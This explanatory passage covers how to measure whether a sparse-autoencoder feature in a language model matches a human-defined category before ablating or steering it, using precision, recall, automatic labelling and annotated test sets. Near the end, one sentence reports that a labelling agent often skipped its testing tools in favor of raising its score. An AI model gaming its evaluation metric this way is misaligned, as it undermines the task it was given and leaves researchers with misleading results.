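# Measuring how well a learned feature matches a human-defined category before editing it

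## Learned features, human categories and what an edit changes

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its output. Researchers look inside the network for parts that people can name and understand. In language models, they have found parts that become active in response to the Golden Gate Bridge, Arabic script, or mistakes in computer code. Switching such a part off or turning it up may change what the model writes about that subject without changing its weights (the numbers fixed in training). Whether the edit changes what the editor intended depends on how closely the part follows the subject, and a part with a convincing name can follow it badly. This is why researchers want to measure the match before making the edit.

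### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers repeatedly updates each list, mixing in information from earlier tokens, until the last layer outputs a probability for every possible next token. The lists in between are the model's internal activations. At any one layer, a token's list is a vector x, which is a point in a space with one dimension for each entry.

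A neuron is, roughly, one entry in such a list. Researchers can record every neuron on any input and can silence or stimulate it at will, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out, but a single neuron seldom has a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a server) and Korean text. A neuron in the image model Inception v1 responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and an editor who silenced the first one to get rid of Korean would also disturb how the model handles citations and dialogue.

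The best-known explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored in very small networks. A network may store more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, a particular mixture of many neurons, and allowing the directions to overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which two features, each either present (1) or absent (0), share one number, h = f₁ − f₂. An h of 1 is read as the first feature being present, −1 as the second, and 0 as neither. This reading is wrong only when both are present and cancel out. If each is present independently with probability p, that happens with probability p², so two features that each appear in one in a hundred inputs are misread in one in ten thousand. A network can therefore store a subject like fruit, which is absent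 from nearly all text, this way with few errors.

A neuron can respond to several features even without superposition, because the architecture's axes need not line up with the directions that training picks, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, also points out. If two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features although the features don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues found polysemantic neurons even in models that they had trained to be too sparse for superposition, and they explain this with a small calculation. Suppose that a model has one on-off neuron, and that text comes in four equally likely kinds, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model predicts A's token with certainty and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three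 tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, which lowers the loss to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favors the neuron with two meanings.

### Sparse autoencoders

If meanings sit along directions, one can try to find the directions. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It learns to rewrite each x as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Their SAE has two halves. The encoder computes one number for each feature i:

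fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of learned weights, bᵢ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The product wᵢ · x is large when x points the way wᵢ does. The decoder then tries to rebuild x:

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + f_F(x)d_F

Each dᵢ is the direction belonging to feature i, F is the number of features in the dictionary, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these so as to make the following quantity small, on average, over a great many tokens:

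‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on every active feature, weighted by λ. This penalty makes the autoencoder sparse, because a feature tends to go to zero on a token where it doesn't reduce the reconstruction error enough to offset its penalty.

The number fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation on that token (taking dᵢ to have length one). A feature has a value on every token, usually zero. Since x includes information from the words before it, the same word can get different values in different sentences. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features, and in each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. If some of the model's information about fruit is in the part the dictionary doesn't reconstruct,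 subtracting a feature from x will not remove it.

Later designs enforce sparsity differently. Shi and colleagues describe TopK autoencoders, which keep only the largest few activations on each token, and JumpReLU autoencoders, which learn a separate threshold for each feature and set anything below it to zero. The choice of design may matter to someone editing a feature because it determines when the feature counts as active.

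The training objective contains no reference to fruit or any other human category. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, a study of image models, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither the architecture nor good reconstruction justifies assuming that features match human concepts, so the match has to be checked. Shi and colleagues call the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) "latents" rather than "features" because it is still in question whether they are the model's own features. "Feature" remains the common word. A feature's label, the short description that makes it look like a concept, usually comes from another language model given samples of text on which the feature is active.

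### A category, its boundary and the four cells

A human-defined category has members, non-members and a written rule to tell them apart. Suppose that an editor wants a model to stop producing content about fruit, and finds a feature labelled "fruit" in the model's SAE. (The editor, the feature and every figure for it are invented.) Let the rule be that a sentence belongs to the category if it refers to edible fruit as a food or a crop. A sentence about slicing a mango is in, and one about a late train is out. Tomatoes are a borderline case, because they are fruit to a botanist and vegetables to a cook, and a sentence about strawberry-scented shampoo may be another. The editor draws the category's boundary to suit a purpose, while training sets the feature's boundary through wᵢ and bᵢ, so the two have no particular reason to coincide.

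To compare them, both must give a yes or a no. The rule does so already, apart from the disputed cases. A feature fires on a token when its activation there exceeds a stated threshold. Klotz and colleagues set the threshold at zero; Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, sets it at one millionth. For a whole sentence one needs a further convention, and a simple one is that the feature fires on the sentence if it fires on any token in it. Every sentence then falls into one of four cells. Here are seven, with invented results:

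| | Member of the category | Not a member |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature fires** | "She sliced a mango for breakfast." "The orchard sells apples by the crate." "Mash two bananas into the batter." | "Apple reported higher revenue." |
| **Feature does not fire** | "Lychees are in season." "He packed dried figs for the hike." | "The train to Leeds was late." |

The sentence about Apple's revenue is a false alarm. The lychees and the figs are misses.

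Precision is the share of firings that fall on members:

precision = members on which it fires ÷ all inputs on which it fires = 3/4 = 0.75

Recall is the share of members on which the feature fires:

recall = members on which it fires ÷ all members = 3/5 = 0.60

Precision is calculated from the top row of the table and recall from the left-hand column. Both rightly leave out the late train example, because nearly all text is about something other than fruit. A feature that never fired would be correct about almost every sentence in a newspaper, but its recall would be zero.

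*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) defines a monosemantic neuron as one that activates if and only if a certain feature is present. This requires both perfect recall (the "if") and perfect precision (the "only if"), and real features can fail either requirement. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined public SAEs for Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters. One feature labelled "references to coffee" also fires on "coffin", and seems to respond to the letters "coff". Another, labelled "words related to coffee", fired on "frappuccino" and "arabica" but on nothing else in their list of coffee terms. Anyone who relied on these labels to detect coffee would get false positives from the first feature and many misses from the second.

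Script is an easier subject than coffee because a computer can recognise it from the characters alone. Bricken and colleagues used this to check a feature for Arabic script over a very large sample. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of all tokens in their training data (its base rate) and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active (the feature's precision). The feature therefore picks out Arabic about 600 times better than chance, but almost one in five of the tokens that activate it are something else. Precision also rises with the strength of the activation, from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where the activation is above 5, so a precision figure is hard to interpret without its threshold.

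In a handful of random examples, the same feature failed to fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. Bricken and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activation and a score for Arabic script. That figure reflects both false positives and misses, and they don't report recall separately. They call precision "specificity" and recall "sensitivity", but in medicine specificity means the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears.

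### Ablation and steering

There are two basic ways to edit a model through a feature. Ablation removes the feature's contribution from the activations and lets the rest of the model run on what is left:

x′ = x − fᵢ(x)dᵢ

Ablating a feature subtracts nothing where the feature's activation is zero. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic feature on a short passage, the model became worse at predicting every token in Arabic script and slightly better at predicting the full stop.

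Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction. In the form that Duan uses,

x′ = x + αdᵢ

where α is a number that the editor picks, positive to push the model towards the feature and negative to push it away. The addition takes place whether or not the feature fires. Clamping, a near relative, sets the activation to a chosen value. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value led Claude to identify itself as the bridge, on a prompt where the feature had been inactive.

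What a "coefficient" multiplies varies in practice, so it needs checking. Ronge and colleagues add to the feature's activation a multiple of that activation, so a coefficient of −1 would amount to an ablation and anything lower drives the feature below zero. With a coefficient of −2 on a well-behaved coffee feature, the model no longer mentioned Arabica coffee when prompted about a Swedish breakfast item grown mainly in Brazil. It wrote "100% natural" and discussed vitamins instead. With −20 on the feature that also fires on "coffin", they gave the model a sentence about a funeral at which five people lowered something. The unedited model wrote about a coffin, while the edited one used other words, such as "casket".

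Ronge and colleagues use two conditions from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben for saying that part of a model represents a concept: the part becomes active on instances of the concept, and manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the output. Precision and recall help assess the first condition. Testing the second requires an intervention, whose result an editor would like to predict. For the invented fruit feature, false alarms would lead the edit to damage content the editor meant to keep, such as the news about Apple's revenue. Misses would leave part of the category unedited, so the model would keep writing about lychees and figs.

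## Why automatic labels come out broader or narrower than the feature

An editor who wants to change how a model handles fruit can't read through tens of thousands of features, so they usually search the features' labels on a site such as Neuronpedia, which publishes labels and activation records for the SAEs of many open models. A language model typically guessed each label after seeing a few dozen passages at most, so the label "fruit" can be broader or narrower than the feature it describes.

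The research group EleutherAI illustrates both with a feature that activates on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" would be too broad, since the feature doesn't activate on bus stops. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" would be too narrow, since it leaves out "won't stop". If the category is whatever the label describes, a label that is too broad gives the feature low recall, and one that is too narrow gives it low precision. EleutherAI uses the two terms the other way round, because it treats the label as a prediction and the feature's activations as the truth. A label can also be too broad and too narrow at once. The invented "fruit" feature doesn't activate on lychees and dried figs, which its label covers, but does activate on Apple's revenue, which its label doesn't cover.

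### How a feature gets its label

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes a labelling process that many others have since used or adapted. The process starts by running 10 million tokens of text through the model and recording where each feature activates. Some features are so specialised that they don't activate anywhere in this text. In the SAEs used for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, there were about 131,000 features per layer, and 15% of them never activated, so there was nothing to base a label on.

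For each remaining feature, Paulo and colleagues show a language model, the explainer, 40 passages of 32 tokens each. Markers surround the tokens on which the feature is active, and a list after each passage gives the strength of each activation. The explainer writes a short description of what the marked tokens have in common, and this becomes the label. They estimate that labelling a million features costs $200.

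The label then gets a score for how well another language model call, the scorer, can use it to predict where the feature is active. In simulation, the oldest form of the test, the scorer predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In detection, the scorer sees whole passages and picks out the ones that activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks are on the right tokens. For example, given the label "fruit" and the sentence "She sliced a mango for breakfast", a good scorer would predict a high activation on "mango" and zero elsewhere in simulation, and would pick out the sentence in detection. In fuzzing, it would accept a mark on "mango" and reject one on "breakfast".

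Guessing gets about half of the detection and fuzzing questions right, and random labels had a median score of 0.51. The real labels had a median of 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, but a quarter of them scored below 0.63 on detection. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 of the labels fitted the text. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, so the scores roughly follow human judgment. Detection and fuzzing scores can also differ widely for the same label. A label about verbs that link a subject to additional information scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The scorer could recognise a suitable verb when it was marked, but the label was too vague for it to pick out the right sentences.

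### Labels that are too broad

The explainer usually sees only passages that activate the feature. These show which properties the passages share, but not which of those properties are necessary for activation. If every passage about fruit comes from a recipe, the passages fit both "fruit" and "fruit in recipes", and the explainer will probably write the simpler label. A near-miss, such as a sentence about fruit in an orchard that doesn't activate the feature, would show that "fruit" is too broad.

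*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE feature that fires on the expression "under someone's belt", as in "ten years of experience under her belt". Its label was "belt". A model that writes sentences from this label will write about leather and buckles, and those sentences don't activate the feature. Someone who ablated the feature to stop a model from discussing clothes would instead change how the model handles an idiom about experience.

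*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-5 in several roles to produce the missing near-misses. GPT-5 reads the ten passages with the highest activations, proposes several explanations, writes a sentence to test each one, checks how strongly the feature responds, and then accepts, rejects or refines the explanation. For one feature of a transcoder (a close relative of an SAE) in Qwen3-4B, Neuronpedia's method gave the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". Test sentences with "won't" and "don't" produced no activation, so the system narrowed the label to the contraction "can't". It also tested a feature in Gemma 2 2B that fires on locks in computer code, which keep two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. That feature did not activate on a sentence about a man turning the lock on a door.

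Han and colleagues measured the improvement by having a model write new sentences from the label alone. Their "generative accuracy" is the share of these sentences that push the feature above half of its highest activation in the original ten passages. SAGE had higher generative accuracy than Neuronpedia's method in all twelve combinations of model and layer that they tried. The largest relative gain was from 0.12 to 0.67 and the smallest from 0.75 to 0.97. The correlation between simulated and real activations rose much less, by at most 0.18, and in one layer it did not rise at all. Some of the difference between the two results is expected, because SAGE spends its run writing sentences meant to activate the feature, and generative accuracy tests the same skill. The individual figures are also rough because they come from only ten features per layer.

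Near-misses can come from existing text too. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) call automatic labels "overly broad" and look for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. A label that fits both kinds of sentence equally well is inaccurate. EleutherAI suggests finding such sentences by taking passages that activate another feature with a similar direction. For a "fruit" feature, these might be passages that activate a feature for vegetables or desserts.

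Even if an explainer identified the feature's exact range, that range would be hard to describe in a few words. Paulo and colleagues instruct their explainer to keep its interpretations "short and concise" and not to list alternatives. No common noun covers mangoes, bananas, apples and the company Apple but excludes lychees and dried figs, and the nearest is "fruit".

When no noun fits a feature closely, explainer models tend to write vague labels. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) examined the labels GPT-4 had written for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to". One reads "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean all Italian food, the ingredients of a pizza, or both. Another describes punctuation at the end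 of a sentence, "specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should activate on a question mark. With labels like these, someone planning an edit can't tell whether the neuron's response to a given sentence counts as an error.

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) filters out the vaguest labels by having a language model judge features and their labels, with instructions to be conservative about words such as "things" and "terms" and about broad comma-separated lists. Filtering does not supply better labels to replace the ones it removes. Ma and colleagues instead break the explanation into components, so that a feature covering several things doesn't have to fit under one noun, and they refine it by searching a tree of alternatives. They report that both changes improve the quality of explanations.

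A broad label could still fail at the scoring stage if the scorer saw a passage that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature. Huang and colleagues show that this is unlikely for the score that came with the GPT-2 XL labels. That score uses ten passages per neuron: five that contain the neuron's highest activations and five drawn at random from the training text.

Suppose that a neuron fires only on "2000", while its label is "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, and if a test drew equally on both years, recall would be 0.50. The five top passages all contain "2000" and so agree with the label. Only a passage containing "2001" can expose the error, and it would have to turn up among the five random ones. If a share p of all passages contains "2001", the probability of drawing at least one is

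1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

The approximation holds when p is small. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the probability that the scorer sees a counterexample is about 0.5%, and in the other 99.5% of cases the label can get a perfect score. Raising that probability to 95% would take about 3,000 random passages.

If one passage in 5,000 mentions lychees or figs (an invented figure), a score based on five random passages has a 1 in 1,000 chance of including such a passage. Paulo and colleagues use 100 non-activating passages, which raises the chance to 1 in 50. They acknowledge the problem. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of their text, and the relevant word rarely appears in random passages, so those passages can't show whether a feature fires on the word everywhere or only in one context.

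Simulation makes the problem worse, according to EleutherAI. Given the label "the word 'stop'", a simulator can mark every "stop" and still get a high correlation, because most of the ones in its sample activate the feature. The remedy is to choose test passages by what the label describes. If Huang and colleagues' example were tested this way, half of the passages would contain "2001" and the error would be obvious. Ma and colleagues collect similar sentences that serve the same purpose, and found that scoring with them exposed biases in existing labelling methods.

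### Labels that are too narrow

Labels are written from the passages with the highest activations partly because these are easy to describe, but they cover only a small part of a feature's range. Parkhamchuk and Payne, who studied labels for an SAE on Gemma 2 2B, note that weaker activations make up more than 98% of the total and look much noisier. A label based on the strongest activations may describe them accurately but be wrong about most of the occasions when the feature fires. This is the more dangerous error for an editor, because ablation acts wherever the feature is active, including in passages the label doesn't cover.

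In an example from Paulo and colleagues, an explainer given only a feature's top passages labelled it as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. Given passages from across the whole range of activations, it wrote a broader label that also included zones, cushions, the word "buff" and the television character Buffy. The broader label scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, while the narrow one scored 0.80 and 0.74. An editor who trusted the narrow label and ablated the feature might not have expected the edit to affect text about Buffy.

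Sampling passages from the whole range improved scores on average and can fix a narrow label, but it can also make a label too vague. For another feature, the top passages led to a label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both tests. Passages from the whole range led to a label about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.57 and 0.54, little better than chance. Showing the explainer more passages is safer but helps less. When Puri and colleagues increased the number from 5 to 50 for SAE features, their measure of how exclusively a feature responds to what its label describes rose from 0.67 to 0.71.

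Some labels are too narrow because the feature has several meanings and the explainer names only one. Han and colleagues found a feature in Qwen3-4B that fires on "amnesty" and also on "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", which share a run of letters. Huang and colleagues describe a neuron labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" that responds about as much to big or major ones. Among 100 labels with errors of this kind, they found at least six where the neuron also fired on the opposite of what the label described.

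A label that leaves out a detail can be both too broad and too narrow. Huang and colleagues found that a neuron labelled "days of the week" also fires on "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow the word "on", so the label is too narrow. It is also too broad, because the neuron doesn't fire on some days of the week that appear without "on". The preposition seems to affect the neuron's firing more than whether the word is a day.

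The obvious remedy is to let a feature have more than one explanation. SAGE starts with several, tests each separately, and can accept more than one, which is why one of its descriptions includes both "amnesty" and "hamstring". Han and colleagues don't report how much this contributes to their gains.

Testing labels on text generated from them can give high scores to labels that are too narrow. If a model writes ten sentences from the label "'stop' after 'don't'", all ten will probably activate EleutherAI's feature, and the label will get a perfect score even though it leaves out "won't". Sentences written to fit a label can't show what else activates the feature, so this test is good at finding labels that are too broad but poor at finding ones that are too narrow.

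*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to write labels that activate the feature. The model describes the feature from its direction, which is inserted into the model's own activations, rather than from passages of text. The researchers first train it on existing labels from Neuronpedia. It then writes several candidate labels for each feature, and another model writes texts from each candidate. A candidate's score is the highest activation that any of its texts produces. In two further rounds of training, the labelling model learns to prefer high-scoring candidates to plausible ones that score lower.

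The new labels improve on ones that were too broad. Neuronpedia had labelled a feature in Gemma 2 9B as coding syntax related to web development or programming instructions, but a sentence about an HTML template, written from that label, gave an activation of zero. The new label names the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and a sentence written from it reached 135.54, above the feature's recorded maximum of 80.589. Across two layers of the same model, generative accuracy rose from 21% to 46% and from 28% to 55%. But much of this gain does not require special training, since labels that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for Neuronpedia reached 40% and 49%.

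A candidate label's score is the maximum over its texts, so one successful text is enough for a high score. A label that names one strong trigger can therefore score as well as one that covers everything the feature responds to, and may well score higher. An editor could use such a label to identify something certain to activate the feature, but would need other evidence to learn what else activates it.

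### How far labels miss

Huang and colleagues made the first large check of both whether automatic labels were too broad and whether they were too narrow. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 in GPT-2 XL whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of all labels. To find labels that were too broad, they had GPT-3.5 name 20 words or phrases that fitted each label, put each into a sentence, and checked whether the neuron activated. To find labels that were too narrow, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fitted the label.

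On average, the neurons responded to about two thirds of what their labels described (a recall of 0.64), and half of what they responded to was something else (a precision of 0.50). Huang and colleagues swap the two terms, as EleutherAI does, so they report 0.64 as precision and 0.50 as recall. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall and would be 1 for a perfect label, was 0.56. Recall was higher for labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, than for other labels (0.78 versus 0.62). Within this group of neurons, the simulation scores did not indicate which labels were better, as their correlation with F1 was −0.1.

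The same researchers also tested whether an editor could use the labels to choose which neurons to change. Given "The year after 2023 is", GPT-2 XL continues with 2024. They ran a second prompt with a different year, such as 2000, and copied the values of selected neurons from that run into the first. If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001. They did this for several concepts, including numbers, places and verbs, and selected neurons by the scores of their labels, by how closely their activations followed the relevant words, or at random. On most tasks, selecting by label worked about as well as selecting at random. For numbers it worked better than random selection, but still far less well than selecting by activations.

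These results are a poor estimate of how well today's labels fit SAE features, because they concern single neurons, which often have several unrelated meanings, in a model from 2019. The more lasting lesson is that a label can get an excellent score and still be wrong half the time.

Puri and colleagues responded to this weakness by replacing the single score with four measures. Two of them compare the feature's activations on passages that contain the label's concept with its activations on passages that don't. The measure is |2A − 1|, where A is the probability that a passage with the concept activates the feature more strongly than one without it. It is 0 when the two sets of activations look alike and 1 when they separate completely.

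| Measure | How it works | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A model writes passages from the label; \|2A − 1\| compares them with random natural text | The label is too broad or vague to reproduce what activates the feature |
| Responsiveness | A model rates natural passages for the concept; \|2A − 1\| compares those with and without it | The concept makes little difference to the feature |
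| Purity | The same ratings give the feature's precision, averaged over all thresholds | The feature also responds strongly to other things |
| Faithfulness | Researchers scale the feature up, down or into negative values while the model writes, and look for the concept in the output | Changing the feature doesn't make the model write more about the concept |

Faithfulness equals (R − R₀) ÷ (1 − R₀), or zero if R is below R₀. Here, R₀ is the share of outputs that contain the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R is the highest share under any of the changes.

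The feature for "under someone's belt" scores low on clarity because generated sentences about belts don't activate it. It scores high on responsiveness and purity, which are based on natural text. There, the passages with high activations all contain a belt of some sort, and literal belts are probably too rare among the other passages to count against the label. Like scoring methods that use random passages, these two measures fail to detect that the label is too broad, which the generated sentences show.

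Puri and colleagues then applied the measures to neuron labels in Llama 3.1 8B, written by a model trained to do well on simulation. Many labels with high simulation scores had low purity. Among the top 10% of labels by simulation score, clarity and responsiveness were only slightly better than average, and purity was worse. Choosing a feature by its simulation score would therefore not have reduced the risk of side effects on other subjects.

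Features in larger dictionaries were harder to label. When the number of SAE features in a layer of Gemma 2 2B rose from about 16,000 to 65,000, the clarity of Neuronpedia's labels fell from 0.43 to 0.29 and their purity from 0.60 to 0.56. Puri and colleagues suspect that the larger dictionary divides concepts more finely, which makes the exact concept harder to state. A better explainer helps with both measures, as replacing Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, with GPT-4o raised clarity from 0.39 to 0.61 and purity from 0.35 to 0.73.

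Parkhamchuk and Payne read the labels of 50 features in Gemma 2 2B and found 19 of them (38%) unsatisfactory. Delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released, generated the labels with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the explainer. Seven labels were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the text that activates the feature when the feature is better understood by what it makes the model write next. Two were plainly wrong, such as "short substrings" for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u", and three were unclear or too long to be useful. The share of labels with the wrong breadth was therefore 14%, not 38%, based on a small sample and two people's judgment.

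Parkhamchuk and Payne also built an agent that, like SAGE, tests its hypotheses on new sentences, and found no overall improvement. Averaged over detection, fuzzing and a third test based on the similarity between label and text, the agent scored 81.6% on 27 features, against 83.8% for Delphi. Labels by human experts scored 67.6%. One expert described a feature as firing on "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and this label scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider the expert's label more accurate and suspect that its qualifications confused the scorer.

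This result seems to conflict with the large gains that Han and colleagues report. The two teams used different models and measures, and Parkhamchuk and Payne acknowledge that their agent often skipped its testing tools in favor of raising its score. The most likely explanation is that testing hypotheses makes a label more exact, which helps a model write activating sentences from the label but does little to help it sort passages when few of them are near-misses. Exactness matters more to someone editing a feature. The agent costs between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, which is expensive for a whole dictionary but cheap for a single feature that someone is about to edit.

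A high automatic interpretability score is weak evidence that a feature is meaningful at all. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with random baselines and reports scores of 0.90 for the trained SAEs and 0.87 for the baselines.

Labels may also fail because the feature has no describable pattern in the first place. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool for telling these cases apart and had three experts apply it to 16,384 features in Gemma 2 9B. The experts sorted the features into five groups:

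- *Well-explained*: the label captures what the activating passages share.
- *Missed syntax*: the label leaves out a pattern on the surface of the text, such as a common prefix.
- *Missed context*: the label leaves out a topic, domain or tone.
- *Noisy activation*: the activating passages have no coherent pattern.
- *Incoherent splitting*: two features divide a single concept at an arbitrary boundary.

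The experts put 45% to 51% of the features in the well-explained group and 43% to 46% in the noisy group. Only 5% to 9% had labels that missed a pattern the explainer could have found. If this is right, better explainers can fix the labels of fewer than one feature in ten, and most of the remaining failures come from the SAE.

The percentages are uncertain because each expert gave a final verdict by hand on only about a hundred features, and a classifier with limited accuracy extended their judgments to the rest. Kim and colleagues also concede that the noisy group may include features with several meanings and features that make sense only through their effect on the output. Still, all three experts found noisy features to be by far the most common failure. When Kim and colleagues sorted features using only scores and fixed thresholds, they misclassified 58% of the noisy features in their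 reference set as well-explained.

Incoherent splitting was rare, with at most 57 features, but it is the hardest to notice from a label. One feature fires on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which has its own feature. The explanations for both features accurately described the passages that activate them, and an expert noticed the gap only by reading the two sets of passages side by side. Someone who found the first feature by its label and ablated it would have missed "state", the most common word in the group.

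## Writing down the category and building a labelled test set

To measure how well a feature matches a category, an editor needs examples that someone has sorted without looking at the feature. The feature's label can't define the category because it is only a guess about the feature. If the label or the top passages influenced the definition, "fruit" might exclude lychees and dried figs, and recall would rise even though the feature hadn't changed.

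The definition of the category should come from the purpose of the edit. An editor who wants a recipe assistant to stop suggesting fruit to people with an allergy would include jam and juice in the category. One who wants to remove advice about growing fruit would include pruning apple trees and could leave jam out. The same feature may suit only one of these edits.

### A rule that two people would apply alike

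In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, which collects people's own views of what belongs in a category, from prescriptive annotation, which asks everyone to apply a single written view. An edit with one purpose needs prescriptive annotation. To see how much guidance this takes, Röttger and colleagues had 60 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Twenty used their own judgment, twenty had a short definition of hate speech, and twenty had detailed guidelines. Average agreement was 93.7% with the detailed guidelines, but only 72.5% with the short definition, about the same as with personal judgment (73.9%).

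A one-sentence rule such as "refers to edible fruit as a food or a crop" is therefore probably too short. The editor could expand it into numbered clauses with examples (all invented):

| Verdict | Clause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In | 1. Fresh fruit as a food or a crop | "Lychees are in season." |
| In | 2. Dried, frozen or cooked fruit, juice and jam | "He packed dried figs for the hike." |
| Out | 3. Companies, people and colors that share a fruit's name | "Apple reported higher revenue." |
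| Out | 4. Figures of speech | "The talks bore fruit." |
| Disputed | 5. Botanical fruits that cooks treat as vegetables | "Slice the tomatoes." |
| Disputed | 6. Scents and artificial flavors | "This shampoo smells of strawberries." |

The disputed clauses cover sentences that the purpose of the edit doesn't clearly place inside or outside the category. Annotators set these sentences aside, and the editor examines them separately. A sentence isn't disputed just because the feature misclassifies it. For example, the feature gets the sentence about Apple's revenue wrong, but that sentence is clearly outside the category.

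Raw agreement can be high simply because most sentences are outside the category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (agreement − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₑ is the agreement two annotators would reach by chance if each assigned their own share of "in" and "out" labels at random. Suppose that, in a set of 100 sentences, both mark the same 10 as in and the same 84 as out, and each marks three as in that the other marks as out. They agree on 94%. Each has marked 13% as in, so pₑ is 0.13² + 0.87², or 0.77, and κ is 0.73. If one of them had marked everything as out, they would still have agreed on 87% of the sentences, but κ would be zero. Röttger and colleagues used a version of κ for larger groups and report 0.78 with detailed guidelines, 0.15 with the short definition and 0.20 with personal judgment.

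Kappa can also be misleadingly high if annotators don't judge independently. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) had two experts sort SAE features into categories. The experts agreed on 84.2% of the features, for a κ of 0.79, and a third expert settled the rest. But both had seen GPT-4o's suggestions, which may have drawn them towards the same answers. For the same reason, people who label fruit sentences shouldn't see the feature's activations, the feature's label or each other's answers.

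Röttger and colleagues point out that when annotators disagree under a written rule, either someone has misapplied it or the rule is unclear. The editor can find the cause more easily if annotators record the clause behind each decision. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotators usually don't record this, and that those who must give both a label and a guideline may choose the label first and look for a guideline afterwards. If two annotators cite different clauses for a sentence about cider, the rule needs a clause on alcohol. The editor should make such changes during a pilot batch and then keep the rule fixed.

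### Tokens, sentences or documents

The editor also has to decide whether annotators label single tokens or whole inputs. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, list studies of language models that use each approach. Labelling single tokens suits ablation, which also works token by token. But the model reads from left to right, so at the first word of "Apple reported higher revenue" it has not yet reached the words that rule out the fruit. If a feature for the fruit fires there, an annotator who sees the whole sentence would count it as a false alarm.

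A feature has more chances to fire in a longer unit. Suppose a feature fires by mistake on one token in 1,000, independently across tokens, and one firing anywhere counts as firing on the whole text. It will fire by mistake on 2% of 20-token sentences and 39% of 500-token documents. Precision and recall figures for different units are therefore not comparable. For the fruit edit, a sentence is a reasonable unit, provided the annotators and the model see the same surrounding text.

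### Where the labels come from

An existing annotated dataset is the easiest source of labelled examples, and the feature can't have influenced its annotators. Klotz and colleagues used a set of bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes with labelled objects. They warn that the quality and detail of the annotations limit how well any feature can match. For example, if a dataset labelled apples, bananas and oranges but no other fruit, a fruit feature that correctly fired on a mango would be marked as a false positive.

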